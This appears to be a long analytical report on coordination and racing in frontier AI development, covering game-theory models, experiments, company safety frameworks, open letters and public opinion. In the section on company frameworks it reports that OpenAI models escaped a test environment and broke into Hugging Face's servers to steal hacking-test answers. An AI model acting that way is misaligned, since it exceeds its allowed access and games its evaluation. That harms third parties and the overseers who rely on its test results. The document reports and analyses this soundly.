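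The same problem arises when any one member of a group can block something good. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. The vetoes in the draft treaty on superintelligence carry the same risk.

Bostrom and colleagues also raise an objection to their own proposal. Much of what people now see as progress came from individuals who defied the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a blog post, treats this objection as a concession that history doesn't support their case. Bostrom and colleagues answer this objection by saying that people may more easily remember lone actions that turned out well than those that did harm. They also think scientists once deferred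 too much to authority but do so less now.

For AI, it makes sense to judge lone actions by whether others can undo them and whether they help rivals trust one another. For example, an employee who reveals that a company is secretly breaking an agreement makes it easier for everyone else to hold back, but a developer that publishes the weights of a dangerous model leaves everyone else with a model they can't recall.

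### When knowing more about a rival makes things worse

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the Precipice* that rivals can be less safe when they know more about each other.

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's ability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called *µ*, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70% chance that its AI works and a 30% chance of disaster. The teams also have a level of "enmity", which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

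The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from their formulas.

| Enmity | Maximum ability (*µ*) | Teams know nobody's ability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the top row, nobody knows anyone's ability, so each team thinks it has an even chance of winning. A team that took slightly fewer precautions would win a little more often, but it would also risk a disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. These effects cancel out, so neither team gains by giving up any safety.

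If a team knows that its own ability is low, it cuts its precautions to improve its chances. The more able team always wins, so the danger is greatest when both teams happen to be weak.

If everyone's ability is public, the danger comes from close races. Suppose one team has an ability of 1.8 and the other 1.6. The weaker team could win by dropping its precautions, so the stronger team reduces its own precautions until its rival would no longer gain by trying. At full enmity, the leader's safety level falls to the size of its lead, which is 0.2. These two very able teams then produce an 80% chance of disaster because they know their abilities are nearly equal.

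Less enmity makes the race safer in every case. More teams usually make it more dangerous, and with five teams instead of two, the figures in the top row rise to 60%, 67% and 67%. The bottom row shows that public information isn't always the worst case.

The information in this model is about the teams' ability. They already know how dangerous AI is, so the result gives no reason to keep the danger secret. But it does suggest that public rankings of AI models could do harm by showing developers how close their rivals are. A warning that powerful AI is near may also make rivals more afraid both of the technology and of losing the race.

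Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder. In one version of their model, a firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed time before it deploys a new system, as happens when companies use their best systems internally before releasing them. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival can respond, so the firm gains more from cheating.

The results differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model make a single choice and can't react to one another. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can watch each other and change speed at any time, so information lets them respond to cheating. Real companies are more like these firms, since they release models every few months and follow each other closely. Armstrong and colleagues' model may fit the end of a race better, if one side comes to believe that the next system will decide the outcome.

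*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a game based on such a race. Its main result is that falling behind drove players to choose unsafe development. In each round, two players chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development always earned more points in that round, but it raised the chance that the eventual winner would suffer a setback. Two players who always chose safe development could expect 59 points each, while two who always chose unsafe development could expect 68 each before accounting for setbacks. Both players therefore had a higher expected score if they both always chose safety, once the maximum chance of a setback was above about 13%.

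*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had leading language models play the same game and found that the models followed more extreme strategies than people. This is a reason not to rely on language-model simulations to predict how companies or governments would behave. Only the winner of the game could suffer a setback, so it also leaves out the shared danger that matters most for AI.

### Experiments with a disaster that everyone can see coming

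Economists have tested whether a shared danger makes people cooperate. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students at a German university into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each group member. If the group bought too few chips, a "catastrophe" cost every member money. The students first proposed a group target and pledged an amount, then chose privately how much to contribute.

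In ten groups, the students knew that 150 chips would prevent the catastrophe and that it would otherwise cost them €15 each. Eight of these groups prevented it. In another ten groups, the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20, and all ten prevented it. In the remaining 20 groups, the number of chips needed could be anywhere from 100 to 200, and none prevented the catastrophe. Those groups bought about 80 chips on average, although their members had proposed higher targets than members of the successful groups.

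The students in these experiments cooperated when they knew where the danger began, even if they didn't know how bad it would be. Barrett explains the theory behind this in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*. When avoiding a known threshold is worth enough to each country, "nature herself enforces an agreement", because any country that cheats brings the catastrophe on itself.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then examined how much uncertainty makes cooperation fail. An extra expensive chip cost a student €0.95, net of the €0.05 it returned. If the threshold lay within a range of 10 chips, one more chip cut the chance of a €15 loss by 10 percentage points. That was worth €1.50, more than the chip cost. If the range was 20 chips, one more chip was worth €0.75, less than it cost. In theory,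 cooperation should fail once the range is wider than 15.8 chips.

| Chips needed to prevent the catastrophe | Groups out of ten that made sure of preventing it | Students who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145-to-155 version still had at least a 30% chance of escaping. Cooperation collapsed as the range widened from 10 chips to 20, as the theory predicted, and promises became less reliable as the uncertainty grew.

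This is discouraging for AI, since nobody knows how capable a model has to be before it could cause a catastrophe. The training limits in proposed international agreements differ by a factor of a thousand. A developer that goes slightly further than its rivals can tell itself that this step probably won't cause the catastrophe. Governments could all agree that AI might be catastrophic and still fail to agree on a limit, because in these experiments, agreeing on how bad the harm would be helped little when the threshold was unknown.

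Better tests could reduce uncertainty about where the danger begins, but the experiments suggest that a modest improvement may change nothing. Barrett and Dannenberg therefore recommend penalties that don't depend on the natural threshold. They cite the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. Similarly, governments could choose a somewhat arbitrary limit on AI training and set a definite penalty for crossing it, so that each country would know exactly where its losses began.

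No student in these experiments gained from another student's failure, whereas a company that races may take its rivals' customers, and a state may gain military power over its rivals. So the temptation to cheat is probably stronger in AI development than it was in the experiments. But companies and governments can respond to one another repeatedly, while each group of students played for real only once.

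### Does it matter who knows that everyone knows?

Psychologists Kyle Thomas, Steven Pinker and their colleagues tested common knowledge directly in four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Participants played butchers and bakers. A baker could make dinner rolls for a small but certain profit, or hot dog buns for a larger profit that depended on the butcher making hot dogs. The butcher had a similar choice. On some days the price of hot dogs was high enough for both to gain by working together.

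The versions differed in how people learned the price. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, a messenger might tell only the baker, or tell both of them but leave one unsure of what the other knew. In the common-knowledge version, a loudspeaker announced the price to everyone.

In Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), Thomas said that only about 15% of people cooperated when they had private knowledge of the price, compared with about 50% when both knew it but lacked common knowledge, and 85% after the public announcement. The price and possible profits were the same in each case. *Common knowledge promotes cooperation in the threshold public goods game* (Deutchman, Amir and colleagues, 2022) also found that common knowledge helps when a group must reach a target together, because it reduces uncertainty.

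The butcher and baker are in an assurance game, so the result applies to AI developers only if they already accept that the danger is large. In a prisoner's dilemma, a loudspeaker would not change either side's choice, because each would gain by cheating however well it understood the other. A public announcement can also make a race more likely. If a government declares it will never slow down, everyone learns this at once, and each rival has less reason to hold back.

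The experiment suggests that the way leaders announce an agreement between states matters. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI, for example, rests on the two sides' differing accounts. The two governments may have understood each other in private, but officials, generals and companies on each side can't be sure what the other side thinks it promised. A joint text would make this clearer with almost no effort, though it would not show whether either government was keeping its word.

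People also overestimate how much others know. Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, point out that however many layers of "she knows that he knows" two people have, one more could change what they should do. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, had participants read about events such as a car crash. When two characters had watched the crash together, 63% of participants thought it justified to say that each knew the other knew, and so on without end. But 23% thought so even when one character didn't know the other had learned of the crash.

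A government could make the same mistake about AI. Its officials may think that the danger is obvious to everyone and that their rival understands why they are holding back. But if the rival sees only a competitor falling behind, it will race.

### Can a committed minority change what everyone does?

Shared awareness rarely reaches everyone at once, so it matters whether a few committed people can change what the rest do. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the researchers paired people at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both people earned money if they gave the face the same name and lost money if they did not. Every group soon settled on a single name.

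The researchers then added people who had secretly agreed to use a different name every time. In the five groups where this minority made up less than 25% of the members, an average of 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where it made up 25% to 31%, most of the others switched, and at 31% all of them did. In one pair of trials, adding one person to the minority turned failure into success.

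Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure. Earlier theories and observations had suggested figures from 10% to 40%, and the result depends partly on how many past rounds people remember. The players also had no attachment to the old name. People defending an established habit might resist longer, although the researchers' calculations suggested the minority would need to be only slightly larger.

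The experiment most resembles AI development where people mainly want to do what their colleagues do. For example, researchers might come to expect a safety test with every new model, and anyone who left it out would look careless. Each person who adopts such a practice makes it easier for others to follow.

Racing is different because the name that players chose had no value of its own, while a developer that races when others hold may gain a lot. If five of 20 developers committed to holding, the other 15 might take their customers. Even if 19 held, the last could still build the dangerous model. A committed minority would have more power if it controlled something that every developer needed, such as advanced chips or the few hundred people whom Scher and colleagues consider essential to frontier research.

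## Do norms among AI researchers and companies hold?

Since 2019, some AI researchers and executives have tried to restrain frontier AI by withholding models, signing open letters, making promises to governments and writing their own safety rules. These efforts have changed how companies test and release models, but disapproval from peers has not yet led any leading company to give up building a stronger one.

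### GPT-2 and the pause letter

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fluent paragraphs on almost any subject. The company feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so at first it released only a version less than a tenth the size of the full model. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI called this a staged release and hoped it would start a discussion about when researchers should hold back their work.

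Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said in June that he had rebuilt GPT-2 and would publish it, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. In August two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy, which had taken about $50,000 of computing to train. The norm against publishing failed because one team did not follow it, as Bostrom and colleagues' work on the unilateralist's curse would predict.

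OpenAI gave up little by holding back GPT-2, since it had no product to sell. From 2020 the company kept the weights of its main models private and charged for access, so it had a commercial reason for secrecy as well as a safety one.

Anthropic gave up more by showing restraint. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei says the company held back the first version of Claude for about six months because of doubts about its safety. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, while Claude was still unavailable to the public. Anthropic gave up a chance to be first, and its delay did not keep chatbots from the public.

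No leading laboratory announced a pause after the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023. Elon Musk signed the letter and set up a new AI company, xAI, in the same month, and xAI released its first model that November. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, and compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

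Two months after the letter, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. One stated purpose was to create "common knowledge" that many experts took the danger seriously. Such knowledge is only part of what rivals in an assurance game need. Each company could now be fairly sure that the others said they feared a catastrophe, but the statement committed nobody to do anything, so it gave no company a reason to expect the others to hold back.

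### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, with no penalty for breaking them. They promised, among other things, to have outsiders test their models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights from theft and help people recognise AI-generated material. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

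The best study of whether the companies kept their word is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues. It graded all 16 companies on their public disclosures, using a detailed scoring scheme based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

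These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company might guard its weights well and say nothing about it, partly to avoid helping thieves. But a promise that outsiders can't check gives rivals little reassurance, and weight security is the commitment that matters most for preventing proliferation.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks defining when a risk became intolerable. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in February 2025. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Several companies that had signed in Seoul were not among them.

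### Frameworks that companies can rewrite

A company's safety framework usually specifies a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company must have before it continues with a model that has that ability. The company writes the framework, judges whether it has complied and can change the rules.

OpenAI published a second version of its framework in April 2025. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that the head of the responsible team had quietly left that role weeks earlier, less than a year after the company reassigned his predecessor. The new version no longer lists persuasion among the catastrophic risks OpenAI tracks. It also allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had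 changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Other companies added similar conditions. Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that its adoption of its rules might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic's original policy required it to stop training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but the company dropped that promise in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead.

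These conditions are reasonable for a company in an assurance game, where each player should hold back only if it expects the others to. A conditional promise that a company will keep may also be better than an absolute one it would abandon. But the least careful developer can then lower everyone else's standards, and each company decides for itself whether a rival has given it an excuse to lower its own.

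In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers to steal the answers to a hacking test. Several outside experts thought the models might have reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's framework, at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI has not confirmed this. It did shut down the unreleased model involved, and Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios. OpenAI therefore did part of what its framework might have required, but nobody outside the company could make it say whether the models had reached the critical level.

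### "Pacing the Frontier"

A week later, on 28 July, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to back international work on technical methods and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

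The letter's signatories wanted governments and companies to be able to slow down later, though they did not ask anyone to do so. They wanted that ability because every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone.

The GitHub user akrolsmir saved the list of signatories that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and only 18 from everywhere else. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Nearly a quarter signed anonymously. The total had reached 1,324 by the start of August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

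Support for the letter varied by company. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes an estimate that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed by that evening. xAI was conspicuously missing. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

The signatories agreed on little beyond the request itself. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Google's Danny Sawyer thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan would be better than panic in a crisis. John Schulman, Thinking Machines' chief scientist, thought the letter would mainly help by building shared awareness that companies needed to coordinate. He hoped the companies would design the methods themselves before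 the government stepped in.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the letter was too soft because "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's security failures to the end of humanity. Mowshowitz replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and had allowed so many people to sign. Both are right. Because of the ambiguity, the letter shows each company that many people at the others want the option to slow down, but not how much danger they would need to see before using it.

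Critics also doubted the signatories' sincerity. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive: "It is their company. They could just stop." Most of the signatories were employees who couldn't stop their company, but Sinofsky's point is a fair challenge to executives such as Amodei. A company that stopped alone might only hand the lead to another company, but a chief executive can slow down a little without losing the race.

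### Amodei's proposals and the charge of self-interest

On 9 September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the letter, resigned and warned publicly that companies were racing to build systems they might not be able to control. Three days later Amodei called for an actual slowdown, arguing that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face might have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable. He thought one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

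His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators much the same access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise forbid it.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China, as far as they can verify compliance.

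Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman agreed to it within hours, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the "details need working through", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves.

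*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposed five principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes in detail the principles and the steps Anthropic had taken on its own.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does voluntarily |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess each frontier model before training and internal use as well as before release | Publishes risk reports |
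| Testing and audits | Government or licensed testers examine models, and regulators can block dangerous ones | Tests models before release |
| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier company admits them | Has begun working with them |
| Speed limit | A much more capable model can't help build its successor for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work | Waits 14 days, as an experiment |
| Pacing | Regulators block models whose abilities outrun their safeguards | Has delayed its next model's pre-training by at least six weeks |

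The six-week delay is the clearest case so far of a leading company slowing down voluntarily, without an accident prompting it. But the delay is small, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time. Amodei presents these steps as experiments the company can change. He still opposes a pause because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely.

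Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a different proposal the same day, for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Each company would prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column, quotes him as saying that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs but the rules would not work for the many small, specialised models that businesses use. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks had also suggested in September that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated".

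Amodei's law would apply only to frontier companies, so most of the models Sacks mentions would be exempt. Amodei also thinks obeying the law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits, which would not help Anthropic. But the charge has some merit for a company just reaching the frontier, because it would take on costs that its older rivals already bear. A slowdown would also help whoever is ahead when it begins. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public only eleven days earlier. These interests are a good reason for someone other than the leading companies to write the rules, but they don't show that the danger is invented.

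Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no law in response.

### A rival norm of openness

Microsoft published a letter defending open-weight models four days before "Pacing the Frontier" appeared. Willison writes that 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. According to the letter, publishing a model's weights is the responsible choice because outsiders can then find the model's faults and develop safeguards. The letter also defends distillation as a normal way to improve models.

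Anthropic replied three days later that it had never sought a ban on open weights. It asked for chip controls, safety tests, and limits on industrial-scale distillation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

OpenAI supported both letters, which is consistent if a company wants to slow the most powerful models and publish safer ones. The norms conflict when a developer is about to publish a model close to the frontier. Supporters of pacing think the developer should wait, while supporters of openness may think it selfish to withhold the weights. This disagreement can divide a single company. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed "Pacing the Frontier", its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning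 our values".

A developer that publishes a dangerous model can now expect plenty of approval as well as disapproval.

### Ostrom's conditions for self-government

Groups sometimes enforce their own rules without a government. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for centuries, and looked for what their arrangements had in common.

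One of Ostrom's cases is Törbel, a Swiss village where a rule from 1517 forbade people to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. An official fined offenders and kept half the money. Farmers around Valencia in Spain have long taken disputes over irrigation water to a court that meets outside the cathedral every Thursday. Four of the conditions she identified are especially relevant to AI companies.

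*Clear membership.* In Törbel everyone knew who had the right to use the pasture. The leading American AI companies know one another too, but any company with enough chips and skilled people can join them without accepting their rules.

*Monitoring.* AI companies can't see one another's training runs the way villagers could count a neighbour's cows. Embedded evaluators are the nearest equivalent. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks companies have done some good by admitting these evaluators but haven't given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. The companies also have trouble monitoring themselves. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July attack days before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

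*Graduated sanctions.* In lasting communities, a first offence usually brings a small penalty, and repeated offences bring larger ones. AI companies can lose staff and reputation. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that the companies then take more interest in those practices. This is a mild sanction, and few penalties fall between it and a government order to switch a model off. Small penalties also suit AI less well than a shared pasture, because one dangerous model might do far more damage than one extra cow.

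*Means of settling disputes.* The companies have no equivalent of Valencia's court and mostly argue in essays and social media posts. Hassabis has proposed an industry-wide standards body that would test frontier models before release (Sharma, 2026, *From AI race to AI brakes*). Such a body could also decide whether a company had broken the rules.

Ostrom also found that groups govern themselves better when outside authorities respect their right to make their own rules. Antitrust law could deny AI companies that right, since companies that agree to develop a product more slowly may look like a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support.

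The industry therefore meets the first two conditions in part and barely meets the others. This helps explain why norms about testing have held up better than norms about speed. All the major laboratories test their models before release, and Mowshowitz thinks it would now be "insane" not to. Companies lose much less by testing than by giving up a lead, and outsiders notice when a company publishes no results. But a company that quietly speeds up its training may gain a great deal before anyone finds out.

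### How safe is it for insiders to speak?

Employees see what their company is doing, so they could make up for some of the weak monitoring. In October 2026, OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, raised doubts about whether employees can do this safely.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job," as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning.

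Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to preserve that ability. He says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety groups, and he denies leaking intellectual property. Wang warned that remaining staff would now be afraid to raise concerns.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. According to its statement in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the breach went beyond what they had described in their public letter. OpenAI has not said publicly what else the breach involved. In the same statement, it says the decisions were not about raising safety concerns. It also says it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

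Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company may have good legal reasons not to discuss former employees, and some leaks would justify dismissal. But other employees can't tell either, so those who work with outside evaluators may become more cautious even if OpenAI acted fairly. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the researchers asked the company to set out clearly how staff may work with such groups. Clear rules would reduce that caution even if what happened in October is never settled.

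Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports an earlier case, in which OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner says he was fired for taking security concerns to the company's board.

California's SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks from company retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers with the power to investigate. Those recipients do not include nonprofit evaluators, and the dispute between OpenAI and the researchers is about sharing information with one. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that large majorities in both parties might support federal protection for AI whistleblowers.

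Resigning is another way to enforce a norm. Coxon's resignation helped make the September debate public. But each person can resign only once, and doing so leaves the company with one fewer worried employee.

### Do Chinese developers share these norms?

The economist Christian Catalini objected to "Pacing the Frontier" by asking why China would wait if American laboratories slowed down. Almost all the signatories worked for four American companies, so the letter provides little evidence of what Chinese researchers would accept.

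Chinese scientists and companies have endorsed some of the same ideas. In March 2024 the computer scientist Andrew Yao and other Chinese researchers met Western colleagues in Beijing and agreed on "red lines" that AI should not cross, such as copying itself without human approval or helping people make weapons of mass destruction. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments through a national industry association. Like the American companies at the White House, they promised to test their models and manage risks, but they did not agree to slow down.

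Moonshot tried to keep hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, which suggests that at least one leading Chinese developer accepts some responsibility for what people do with its weights. But Moonshot and its Chinese rivals still published strong models, and their shortage of chips gives them a commercial reason to keep doing so.

Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. It promised to withhold any model whose risks it considered intolerable, but it was free to decide which risks those were. The next year, METR counted twelve companies with safety frameworks, and Z.ai was not among them. Z.ai later published GLM-5.2, the model that refused no requests in SaferAI's tests.

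## Does public concern change what governments do?

AI companies can rewrite their own safety promises, but they have to obey laws. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and some politicians now campaign on the issue. So far this concern has led to many local restrictions on data centres but very little national law.

### What people think about the pace of AI

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

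Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives similar figures for February. In that survey, 63% said AI was advancing "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly", while 16% were not sure.

This majority already existed in 2023. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* describes a poll of 1,001 Americans from that year in which 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, released the poll, and its question differed from the later ones, so the figures don't give a precise trend. But most voters seem to have wanted slower development for at least three years, so their opinion alone can't explain why politicians began to talk differently in 2026.

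The parties may have moved apart. YouGov (2026) found at the start of June that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports 76% and 54% in the September poll. President Trump had spoken out against a slowdown shortly before the September poll, and some Republicans may have followed him. Differences between the two polls may also explain some of the change.

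Opinion varies more between countries. Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries asked whether AI's growing use in daily life made people more concerned or more excited. In the median country, 34% were more concerned, 16% were more excited and 42% felt both equally. About half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% of South Koreans. The survey did not ask about the pace of development or include China.

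### How many people vote on it

A politician can safely ignore a majority if few of its members vote on the issue. Pollsters have measured how much issues matter to voters in several ways. In July, Puck (2026) asked voters for the most important issue facing the country. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an October AP-NORC survey in which 1,119 adults could name several issues that mattered to their vote. The AP Voter Poll asked more than 100,000 people who voted in November's midterms how much various issues had affected their choice, according to Boston 25 News' *Inflation, tariffs and a voter revolt* (2026).

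| Poll | What it measured | AI | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puck, July | Single most important issue | 2% | Cost of living, 29% |
| AP-NORC, 8–12 October | Among the most important issues | 35% | Economy, 85% |
| AP Voter Poll, October–November | A "crucial" factor in the vote | about 25% | High prices, about 50% |

These results are compatible because many people care about AI, but very few care about it more than anything else. In the AP Voter Poll, about six in ten voters said AI would hurt society more than help it, so more than half of those worried voters did not consider it crucial to their vote.

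In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 72% of adults opposed having an AI data centre built in their community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of midterm voters. Yet in April, only 6% of senior congressional staff surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues.

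Voters who wanted slower development also had no obvious party to choose. Pew Research Center (2026) reported in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for superintelligence development to be banned until there was both broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The ban would therefore stay in place without public support, even if scientists were satisfied.

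More than 50,000 people had signed within weeks, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. They included five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, religious leaders and political figures from left and right. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults that ran from 29 September to 5 October. About two-thirds thought nobody should create superintelligence, at least until it was proven safe and controllable.

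That condition is easy to agree with, and the institute was campaigning for the ban. An earlier poll suggests people mainly want something milder. In TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute says respondents to its 2024 poll did not see stopping AI as an option, but did not want to let companies do whatever they liked either.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that the statement didn't explain how a ban would work and that a ban would be very hard to carry out. Scott Alexander and others replied that a public consensus motivates people to work out the details. There is little evidence yet that this statement has motivated anyone to do that. Barnett and his colleagues have drafted a detailed treaty, but they had published technical requirements for a halt before the statement appeared.

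No government has adopted the ban. The statement's main achievement so far is probably showing that support for a ban extends well beyond AI researchers and a single political party, which gives politicians who favour a ban less reason to fear being alone.

### From an event to a decision

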